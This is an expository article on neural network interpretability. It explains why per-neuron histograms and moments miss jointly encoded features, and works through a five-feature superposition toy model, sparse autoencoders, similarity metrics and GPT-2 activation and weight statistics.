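# What marginal statistics of neurons and weights miss about learned features

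## Marginal statistics, joint structure and learned features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer can have thousands of neurons, so anyone studying what a network has learned must summarize their activity, and the easiest way is to describe the neurons one at a time. The distribution of one variable, ignoring all the others, is its marginal distribution, and a marginal statistic is any number or plot computed from marginal distributions alone. The joint distribution covers all the variables together, including how they depend on one another. It determines the marginal distributions, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals.

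Neural networks often represent what they learn in combinations of neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how several units can jointly represent one concept. Summarizing each unit separately can miss such a concept entirely.

### Activations and weights as tables

Suppose a researcher records one layer's activations on ten thousand inputs in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Most everyday summaries use a single column: the neuron's mean activation, the share of inputs on which it fires, its histogram, or its excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, equal to zero for a Gaussian). A list of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also uses one column, plus the row labels. Pooling all the columns into one histogram discards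 even the information about which neuron produced which value.

Marginal statistics ignore which values occur together in a row of the table. Shuffling each column separately leaves every mean, histogram and kurtosis unchanged, but the rows no longer correspond to anything the network did.

The layer's weights form a second table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input from the previous layer. A neuron multiplies each input by the corresponding weight in its row, adds the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The "distribution" of the weights describes how often each value appears in the table, and it is usually plotted as one histogram of all the entries. Rearranging the entries leaves the histogram unchanged, but almost any rearrangement of a trained layer's weights would change what the layer computes.

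Analysing networks one neuron at a time is still standard practice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as one of the main approaches to language models, and describes an attempt to write a short explanation for each neuron of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The explanations tracked the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons received an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations.

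Some researchers look for "language neurons", which respond differently to, say, French and English text. Earlier methods counted a neuron as active whenever its value was positive and compared how often this happened in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the overlap between the neuron's whole activation distributions in different languages, so it can detect neurons whose differences lie among the negative values. This statistic is more detailed, but it still describes one neuron at a time, so both methods would miss a language distinction that only a combination of neurons carries.

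### Two small examples

If two neurons can only be on or off, and each is on for half of the inputs, their marginal distributions don't determine how often they are on together. If both are on for a share q of the inputs, then both are off for a share q as well, and each neuron is on alone for a share of ½ − q. Any q between 0 and ½ is possible.

| Relation | Both off | Only first on | Only second on | Both on | Total correlation |
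|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 bits |
| Identical | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 bit |
| Opposite | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 bit |

The last column needs a definition. The entropy H of a variable measures its unpredictability in bits: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2. Total correlation adds up the entropies of the single variables and subtracts the entropy of all of them together:

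TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the joint distribution is from the one the same marginals would produce if the variables were independent. For two variables, it equals their mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the variables are independent. Austin (2018), in *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures*, credits it to Satosi Watanabe's work of 1960.

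In the example, each neuron has 1 bit of entropy, so the individual entropies sum to 2 bits for every pair. The joint entropy is 2 bits for the independent pair and 1 bit for the identical and opposite pairs, where one neuron's value determines the other's. Total correlation is the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy, so it is 0 bits for the independent pair and 1 bit for the other two. It depends on the joint distribution, so it is not a marginal statistic, but it is a single number that is the same for identical and opposite neurons.

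Austin also notes that replacing each variable with a function of itself can lower total correlation but never raise it. Reducing every neuron to "on" or "off" can therefore remove some of the dependence among neurons but cannot add any.

Three variables can depend on each other even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose three neurons are each either on or off, and the number that are on is always even. The possible patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and suppose each occurs on a quarter of the inputs. Each neuron is then on half the time. Each pair of neurons shows all four of its patterns equally often, so the two are independent and their covariance is zero. But any two of the neurons determine the third. The individual entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

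dit's *Total Correlation*, a page in the manual of a Python library for information theory, has the computed values: 1 bit for the three together and 0 for a pair of them. The same page gives 1 bit for four and for five neurons under a parity rule. In those cases even a check of every triple, or every group of four, would find nothing. So moving from single columns to pairs helps with the first example and does nothing for the second.

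The room for such hidden structure grows quickly. Ten on/off neurons have ten marginal frequencies, while their joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers.

### Two theorems about marginals

Sklar's theorem, named after the mathematician Abe Sklar, makes the gap exact. A cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability that a variable is at most x. The theorem states that for any joint distribution there is a function C with

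F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)),

where F₁ to F_d belong to the single variables. C is a copula: a joint distribution function on the unit cube whose own marginals are all uniform. In short, a joint distribution equals its marginals plus a copula, and the copula holds the dependence. The converse matters more here. Any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so for variables with continuous distributions a full set of histograms rules out no copula whatever.

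Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, found that Sklar's French original does not contain the theorem in its textbook form, which later authors assembled from three separate results. Geenens argues that the textbook form overstates the separation into marginals and dependence, which is clean only when every variable is continuous. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) explains that the distribution functions of discrete variables jump, so the data determine the copula only at the points of a grid. For the two on/off neurons above, the only informative grid point is (½, ½), where the copula equals the probability that both are off. That probability is ¼, ½ or 0 in the three cases.

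Real neurons often fall under this exception. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron's output may be exactly zero on a large share of inputs. The marginals then partly limit how neurons can depend on each other. For example, a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs cannot be a copy of one that fires on 50%. The weaker claim, that the marginals do not determine the joint distribution, still holds in every case.

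One-dimensional summaries can still capture joint structure if they include directions other than the neuron axes. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and projecting activation vectors onto it gives one number per input, like a new column in the activation matrix. The Cramér–Wold theorem states that the marginal distributions along all directions together determine the joint distribution. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) starts from this result. The marginals of individual neurons cover only d of these directions, one per neuron.

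For the pair of neurons, one extra histogram, of the sum of their activations, separates all three cases. Independent neurons give 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼; identical neurons give only 0 or 2; opposite neurons always give 1. For the parity example, the extra histogram has to be taken along a direction that involves all three neurons. Their sum is 0 or 2 under the parity rule, while three independent neurons would also produce 1 and 3.

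In general, no finite number of directions is enough to tell two distributions apart. Fraiman and colleagues cite constructions in which a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian distribution agree on any chosen finite set of projections. If both distributions are known to be elliptical, a family that includes the Gaussians, then (d² + d)/2 is the minimum number of suitably chosen lines needed to tell them apart. The axes and the diagonals between pairs of axes form such a set. For Gaussians, this works because the covariance of two neurons can be calculated from their variances and the variance of their sum. A layer of 1,000 neurons would need 500,500 lines, compared with the 1,000 covered by examining each neuron separately. Random directions are a poor substitute because most of them yield nearly Gaussian histograms, under conditions that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman worked out.

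### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Which directions are worth looking at depends on what the network has stored along them, and here the vocabulary is less settled than the statistics. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use "feature" for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being Python code. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for a subspace of the activation space, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. The usual working model joins the two: a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a direction in activation space represents it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state this linear representation hypothesis as

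h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ,

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in that input, and wⱼ is its direction.

If wⱼ points along a single neuron's axis, that neuron's column shows the feature. If wⱼ runs across several neurons, the feature has a distributed representation. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to show how much the choice of code matters, an example that goes back to the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. For four colours and four shapes, one code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. Another uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents each object as a combination of the two. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on/off units have sixteen patterns.

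The dense code, which gives each of sixteen objects its own on-off pattern across four neurons, is the worst case for summary statistics. If the objects are equally common, each neuron fires for half of them and the four neurons are independent. Reassigning the patterns among the objects changes what every neuron responds to but doesn't change the joint distribution of activations, so recovering the features requires the inputs as well as the activations.

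A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. The standard demonstration is a toy model by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Superposition can cause polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also arise without it. People often conflate the two terms, and Gurnee and colleagues describe polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition.

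Shi and colleagues use two features, f₁ and f₂, in a layer of two neurons to show that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Each neuron initially carries one feature. Rotating the code by 45° makes the first neuron carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons then respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are still only two features in two dimensions, their directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers them perfectly.

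Whether a marginal statistic detects the rotation depends on the features. If f₁ and f₂ are independent fair bits, the rotation changes each neuron's histogram from two bars to three and raises the total correlation of the neurons from 0 to 1 bit, although the features remain independent. If f₁ and f₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are the rotated neurons, and no statistic of the activations, marginal or joint, can detect the rotation.

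Trained networks may avoid such rotations. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately makes the neuron axes preferred directions, so Gurnee and colleagues expect individual neurons to be more meaningful where this happens. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. The residual stream has no such preferred axes.

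Features may fail to align with neurons even when the network has preferred axes. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y, which it does by computing approximate squares of x + y and x − y. Each neuron therefore fires when either number is large, even though the problem has only two dimensions and doesn't require superposition. The essay gives no clear example of this from a full-sized model, and it attributes a substantial part of the polysemanticity seen in practice to superposition. Polysemantic neurons are therefore evidence of superposition, but fairly weak evidence on their own.

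### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have named in advance, such as the tense of a verb. A linear probe learns one direction and a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 reads a single neuron, and one with larger k can read a distributed feature. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the layer, but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses the property. Olah notes that in the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, a linear probe for "red" would succeed although the code has no separate feature for red. A linear probe can also fail on features that the layer does encode. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two rarely active features share one neuron. No linear probe can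 explain more than half of either feature's variance, but a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for directions without anyone naming a property first. It is trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its first half computes a value for each dictionary entry, or latent, and training pushes most of these values to zero. Its second half multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction and adds up the results. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into feature directions, with the latents' activations as coefficients. Because the dictionary can be much larger than the layer, an SAE can in principle separate features in superposition. Researchers had scaled the method to models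 with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues. An SAE gives a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but Joshi and colleagues point out that this description need not be unique, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the network.

Probes and SAEs both replace the neuron axes with better-chosen directions, and each direction gives a new column of numbers. Researchers then draw the column's histogram, count how often the direction is active and list its top examples, as they did for neurons. We can therefore ask how the features could change without changing the summary, whether that summary is a neuron's histogram, a pooled plot of weights or a latent's score.

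## A worked case with five features in two neurons

It is easiest to test a summary on a network whose features someone chose in advance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built such networks to find out when superposition occurs. Each network compresses a list x of n feature values into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

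Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. Every feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a series of two-neuron networks on five features of differing importance. When all features were always active, the network stored two of them at right angles. When each feature was inactive on 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. When the five features were equally important and each was active on 5% of inputs, the network stored them in a regular pentagon, with directions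 72° apart.

The regular pentagon is small enough to work out exactly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the features are independent and an active feature always has the value 1.

### What each neuron shows

The two neurons respond to each feature as follows. When several features are active, their rows add up.

| Active feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
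| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Of the inputs, 77.4% have no active features, 20.4% have exactly one, and 2.3% have two or more. Neuron 1 takes the value 0.309 on 8.1% of inputs. Half of these contain feature 2 and half contain feature 5, but the values in neuron 1's column don't distinguish them, nor do they distinguish features 3 and 4. Neuron 2 distinguishes the features in both pairs but stays at zero for feature 1.

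Together, the two values identify exactly which features are active, except when all five are. In that case the features cancel out and look the same as no features at all, which happens on about three inputs in ten million. So the layer loses almost no information, although each neuron on its own is ambiguous.

### Why the first four orders do not depend on direction

A researcher who doubts the neuron axes might look along other directions. Projecting the activations on a direction at angle φ gives

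y = x₁cos(θ₁ − φ) + … + x₅cos(θ₅ − φ),

where θⱼ is the angle of feature j. Neuron 1 is the case φ = 0° and neuron 2 is φ = 90°.

Cumulants make the shape of y easy to calculate. The first three are the mean, the variance and the centred third moment, which measures asymmetry. The fourth, divided by the squared variance, is the excess kurtosis. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its r-th cumulant by cʳ. Therefore

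κᵣ(y) = κᵣ(x) · Sᵣ(φ),  with Sᵣ(φ) = the sum of cosʳ(θⱼ − φ) over the five features.

The first factor describes how a single feature switches on and off. Only the second involves the geometry, so order r carries information about where the features point only if Sᵣ changes with φ.

Powers of a cosine expand into cosines of multiple angles:

- cos²α = (1 + cos 2α)/2
- cos³α = (3 cos α + cos 3α)/4
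- cos⁴α = (3 + 4 cos 2α + cos 4α)/8
- cos⁵α = (10 cos α + 5 cos 3α + cos 5α)/16

When a power of cos α is expanded and summed over five equally spaced angles, the cos kα terms cancel unless k is a multiple of 5. For powers up to the fourth, only the constant terms remain. The fifth power is the first to contain cos 5α, which does not cancel because it has the same value at all five angles.

| Order r | κᵣ of one feature | Sᵣ(φ) | κᵣ along direction φ |
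|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0475 | 2.5 | 0.11875 |
| 3 | 0.04275 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03396 | 1.875 | 0.06368 |
| 5 | 0.01838 | 0.3125 cos 5φ | 0.00574 cos 5φ |

The variance is 0.11875 in every direction, so the two neurons are uncorrelated and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, cannot single out any direction. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, at 0.06368/0.11875², or about 4.5. A single feature has an excess kurtosis of about 15, so mixing the features reduces the heavy tails but doesn't remove them. The remaining excess kurtosis suggests that something sparse is present, but because it is equal in every direction, it doesn't show which directions the features lie in.

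The fifth cumulant does vary with direction. It peaks at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, which are the feature directions, and is equally negative in the opposite directions. Because the mean and the third cumulant are zero, the fifth cumulant is the average of y⁵. The signal is weak, since along neuron 1 that average exceeds its standard error only after about 12,000 inputs.

Using random values between 0 and 1, as Elhage and colleagues do, instead of a fixed 1 raises the excess kurtosis to about 9.4, still equal in all directions. This changes κᵣ(x) but not Sᵣ.

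A full histogram is more informative than its first four moments. The two neurons would have identical entries in the usual table of means, variances, skewness and kurtosis, but their histograms differ. Neuron 1's is lopsided, with bars at 1, 0.309 and −0.809 from single features, while neuron 2's is symmetric. Histograms along every direction would determine the joint distribution of the two neurons' activations, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

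### Shuffling one neuron's column

The neurons are uncorrelated but far from independent. Their total correlation is 0.91 bits, out of a joint entropy of 1.43 bits. Shuffling neuron 2's column removes this dependence.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of each neuron | as above | unchanged |
| Covariance of the neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Total correlation | 0.91 bits | 0 bits |
| Inputs at feature 2's position (0.309, 0.951) | 4.1% | 0.35% |
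| Inputs at (0.309, 0), which no feature produces | 0% | 6.7% |

The covariance and total correlation in the last column are those of a very large sample; a finite table would show small deviations.

On a scatter plot of the original data, inputs with one active feature form the five points of a star, or five rays from the origin if the features vary in strength. After the shuffle, most of the active inputs lie on the two neuron axes and form a cross. Four of the star's points nearly disappear. Feature 1's point remains, falling from 4.1% to 3.3% of inputs, but only because it already lay on an axis and neuron 2 is usually inactive.

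This case is harder than the pairs of on/off neurons, where the covariance would have distinguished independent neurons from identical ones. Here the shuffle leaves both the covariance matrix and the histograms unchanged. It does change a fourth-order joint statistic, the correlation between the squares of the two activations, from 0.23 to zero. But that correlation shows only that the neurons depend on each other, and it would be the same for any rotation of the pentagon.

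### Reading the features back

The network's readout, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), shows that the two neurons contain the features. When one feature is active, Wᵀh equals 1 for that feature, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values. This leaves 0.691 for the active feature and zero for the rest, and multiplying by 1.447 restores the active feature's value to 1. The trained networks that Elhage and colleagues examined use a slight negative bias and lengthen the feature directions to compensate.

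The readout can fail when two features are active together. If they are neighbours, it still identifies both correctly. If they are features 1 and 3, each gets a value of 0.191, which is below the threshold, so the readout misses both. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.618, so the readout wrongly reports it as active.

With each feature active on 5% of inputs, this rarely matters. The readout identifies exactly the right set of active features on 98.9% of all inputs, and on 95% of inputs with at least one active feature. If each feature were active half the time, the readout would be right on only 50% of inputs. The nonlinearity is also essential. At 5% activity, the rescaled ReLU readout explains 87% of each feature's variance, compared with 40% for the best linear readout.

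Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an exact test for how many simultaneous features this kind of readout can always handle. The test adds each feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. If this total is below the squared length of the feature's direction for every feature, some bias recovers every set of up to k active features. For the pentagon, k = 1 gives 0.309, which passes, and k = 2 gives 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, which fails, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time.

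Wider layers can recover more features that are active at once. For 50 equally overlapping directions in 25 neurons, the same theory guarantees that the readout recovers any three active features, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example in which it recovers six. If features switch on independently at random, the number the readout can usually recover grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas in the worst case it grows only with the square root of the number of neurons.

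More elaborate decoders belong to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) state the standard result that if k of n features are active and the encoding roughly preserves distances between sparse lists, on the order of k ln(n/k) neurons are enough for exact recovery. For 8 active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 neurons, up to a constant factor. However, all of these decoders need W, which someone studying a real network doesn't know.

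### How special the pentagon is

Some of what the marginal statistics miss in the pentagon is specific to five features, but the flat covariance is general. A set of directions is a tight frame if the squared projections of any unit vector onto them add up to the same total. If independent features with equal variances lie along a tight frame, the neurons are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues note that, for directions of unit length, tight frames also have the smallest total squared overlap (7.5 for the pentagon, counting each pair twice). So the arrangement that keeps interference low also makes the covariance uninformative about the feature directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves, under its assumptions about toy models, that features sharing a subspace settle into tight frames.

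The flat kurtosis is more fragile. A set of n equally spaced directions in a plane first shows up in the n-th moment, so three features in a triangle would show up in the third moment, and four in a square would show up in the kurtosis. Uneven feature frequencies also break the symmetry. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the pentagon deformed, and once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two opposite pairs. They suspected that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model. A large layer is unlikely to be so symmetric that all its moments up to the fourth are useless.

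Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of higher-order structure. It assumes that the data are mixtures of independent sources and looks for the mixing directions. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) gives the classical condition for a unique answer, which is that at most one source may be Gaussian. Sparse features suit the method because they are very far from Gaussian. When sources outnumber neurons, a linear map can no longer separate them, but the mixing directions may still be recoverable, according to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024).

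The pentagon is close to a worst case for ICA. A version that searches for extreme kurtosis would find every direction equally good, although the fifth cumulant shows that the data contain the information needed to identify the right ones. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) concerns this problem of finding the rotation of equally spaced directions. ICA is a serious option on less symmetric data, and *ICA Lens* (2026) applies it to the activations of language models as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that needs less compute. The pentagon shows that the first four moments can fail completely, even when computed along every direction, but not that activation statistics in general cannot find features.

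### Correlated features change the geometry

Real features are rarely independent. For example, text that mentions December is more likely than other text to mention Christmas. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put features that occur together at right angles, or side by side if there is no room, and to put features that never occur together in opposite directions. When room is very limited, the network represents two correlated features with a single direction for their sum.

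Correlation between features also makes the covariance informative, but not always in a useful way. Suppose that features 1 and 2 of the pentagon always occur together and the directions stay the same. The variance is then 0.181 along the line at 36°, halfway between the two features, and 0.086 at right angles to it. PCA's first component therefore lies along the 36° line, which matches the direction of neither feature 1 nor feature 2.

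Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations taken from real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia and trained a toy model of the same design to compress these lists. They found that interference, described in the standard account as noise that the ReLU has to filter out, can also help. "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so the presence of one helps the model reconstruct the other.

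For example, the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only active word. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. The ReLU still mattered because it suppressed "Beatles" in similar passages where the word was absent.

In the resulting geometry, related words formed clusters and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occur together in the text. This is very different from a pentagon built to keep features apart. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the months, although none of them was at right angles to all the others. Such arrangements were most common when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. The weight penalty makes them more likely because keeping n features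 apart and filtering the interference takes a total squared weight of about n, while projecting them onto their m main shared components takes only m.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates. The shape of an arrangement also does not reveal its cause, since they show that a circle can form without correlations. The inputs to a network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) are uncorrelated, but the network arranges numbers in a circle because it computes with their sines and cosines.

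### Similarity scores for two networks

Two popular methods for checking whether two networks have learned the same features compare their responses to a shared set of inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the similarity between each network's responses to every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' lists of similarities. The linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same pairwise similarities with a different normalisation. Both methods use whole activation vectors, so neither is a marginal statistic, and rotating a network's activations doesn't change either result.

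Liu and colleagues proved that for uncorrelated features with equal variances, and many inputs, both scores approach

tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) · tr(G_b²)),

where G = WᵀW is a network's table of overlaps between feature directions, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula contains no feature values. Two networks with the same features score highly only if they also pack them in the same way.

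On the pentagon, let network A place features 1 to 5 in order around the circle, and let network B use the same five directions in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, so that neighbours in one network are non-neighbours in the other. Each feature's row in the two overlap tables then contributes 1 for the feature itself and four products of 0.309 × (−0.809) = −0.25, for a total of zero, so RSA and CKA both approach 0. Yet A and B store the same features equally well, and their activations have the same joint distribution. Let network C copy A but replace feature 5 with a new, unrelated feature. A and C score 0.68, though they share only four features. A network that used the same pentagon but shared only one feature with A would still score 0.08, higher than B, which shares all five.

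Liu and colleagues derived an expected score for features packed along independent random directions. It is about m/n when the number of neurons, m, is much smaller than the number of features, n. Two networks with identical features would score about 0.09 if they had 100 neurons and 1,000 features. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the predictions.

They also produced the reversed ranking in simulation. Pairs of networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them when the second network in the fully matching pair was more heavily compressed. The features were still present, and when the researchers compared recovered features instead of raw activations, the score stayed near 1 wherever the layer was wide enough for recovery.

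How much this affects comparisons of real networks depends on whether the networks pack their features independently, which is less likely when features are correlated. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models from different random starting points in each of several settings and correlated their tables of overlaps. For six features in two dimensions, the average correlation was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when features were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Networks trained on the same strongly correlated data may therefore arrive at similar packings, in which case m/n is too pessimistic. But a low RSA or CKA score alone can't show whether two networks learned different features or packed the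 same features differently.

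## Histograms of activations and weights in GPT-2

Unlike the pentagon, which had two neurons and five features chosen by its designers, the GPT-2 models have between 768 and 1,600 coordinates in their residual streams, depending on size, and features that nobody chose. In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture surveyed these models' activations, weights and gradients in *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, mostly by plotting histograms. Conjecture hoped that these easily collected facts would narrow down what could be going on inside a model, but did not expect them to explain its behaviour.

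GPT-2 takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Conjecture made each activation histogram by pooling all the coordinates of the residual stream at one block, over all the tokens of a text. In GPT-2-medium, which has 1,024 coordinates, the histogram was close to a bell curve in both the first block and layer 10, except for a few extreme values. These came from the same few coordinates at every token and in nearly every block, and setting them to zero made the model's predictions much worse.

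Histograms of the weight matrices were also bell-shaped, without comparable outliers. Among the parameters, only those of LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, had clear outliers.

A Gaussian activation histogram doesn't mean that information has been lost, as the earlier example of two rotated Gaussian features illustrates. Conjecture found the histograms puzzling because a sum of many small contributions tends towards a Gaussian whatever the contributions are, which made it unclear how the network keeps specific information through all this mixing.

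### Gaussian, logistic or neither

Some readers of the survey disputed the word "Gaussian". One reported that exponential curves fitted some of the plots well and Gaussian curves did not. Another had unpublished measurements in which activation tails fell off at a rate between e^(−x²) and e^(−x), usually closer to e^(−x). This reader recommended the logistic distribution, a bell curve with exponential tails. A third suggested a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each kind of input.

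The difference between a Gaussian and a logistic distribution is hard to see on an ordinary plot. An MLP input matrix in GPT-2-medium has about 4.2 million weights. Two or three of them would lie more than five standard deviations from the mean if the weights were Gaussian, compared with about 970 if they were logistic.

Conjecture accepted the correction. Its follow-up, *Basic facts about language models during training*, places GPT-2's distributions between the Gaussian and the logistic. The follow-up also examines Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps. Pythia's weights begin as random draws from a Gaussian. In the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values, the histogram changed fairly suddenly to a heavy-tailed shape at about step 20,000 of 140,000. In the MLPs, this happened within the first few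 thousand steps. No standard distribution fitted the final weights. The bulk looked mostly Gaussian, but the tails were heavier than those of a fitted logistic or even a fitted power law.

Conjecture's *Addendum* proposes an explanation based on a simulated residual network with random Gaussian weights. A signal passing through several blocks of this network is multiplied by several random matrices, and products of Gaussian variables have heavy tails. For networks of 10 to 20 blocks, the simulated activations looked much like the trained weights. If this process shaped the weights, matrices near the end of the network should be more Gaussian. That held for the matrices that write to the residual stream but not for those that read from it. The match is qualitative and doesn't explain why trained weights should resemble activations in an untrained network.

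Conjecture first suggested that the weights look Gaussian because they hardly move from their starting values during training. The heavy tails rule this out, since they show that the histogram's shape changed. An unchanged histogram would not have confirmed the explanation, because weights can move without changing the histogram's shape much. The attention output matrix's histogram stayed nearly Gaussian throughout training, even though the matrix's distance from its starting point rose quickly before slowly declining.

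### Why most projections look Gaussian

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved a result that makes bell curves the default for high-dimensional data. Take n data vectors x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, and let n and d both grow. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for every ε > 0:

- the share of vectors with |‖xⱼ‖² − σ²d| > εd tends to zero, so nearly all vectors have about the same length;
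- the share of pairs with |⟨xⱼ, xₖ⟩| > εd tends to zero, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular.

If we project the data onto a direction chosen uniformly at random, the histogram of the projections converges in probability to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².

Neither condition requires the data to look Gaussian. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) gives the example of the corners of a cube centred on the origin. Each coordinate is −½ or ½, so a histogram of any coordinate has two bars, but almost every random projection of the corners is close to a bell curve.

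The original theorem describes a limit, while real networks have a fixed width. Meckes proved a version for fixed n and d. It uses two constants: A bounds how much the squared lengths vary, and B is the largest mean squared projection along any direction. Let f be a test function whose maximum size and maximum slope add up to at most 1, and compare its average over the projected data with its average under the matching Gaussian. The probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most

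√(π/2) · exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 32B),

provided that ε exceeds both 2π√B/√(d − 1) and 2(A + 2)/(d − 1). For the corners of a cube in 1,024 dimensions, A = 0 and B = ¼, so fewer than 1% of random directions give a difference above 0.2. Typical differences are of order 1/√d or smaller.

Meckes also showed that the expected number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian one grows at least exponentially with d. The constants in this second bound are too small to guarantee anything at GPT-2's widths, but the trend explains why finding an informative projection usually takes a deliberate search.

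Activation vectors often differ in length, which breaks the first condition. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) covers this case. If the squared lengths, divided by d, approach a distribution R and the vectors are still nearly perpendicular, most projections are approximately a mixture of mean-zero Gaussians whose variances follow R. Diaconis and Freedman had already shown that these conditions are sufficient for most projections to share a common limit, and Dümbgen and Zerial proved that they are also necessary.

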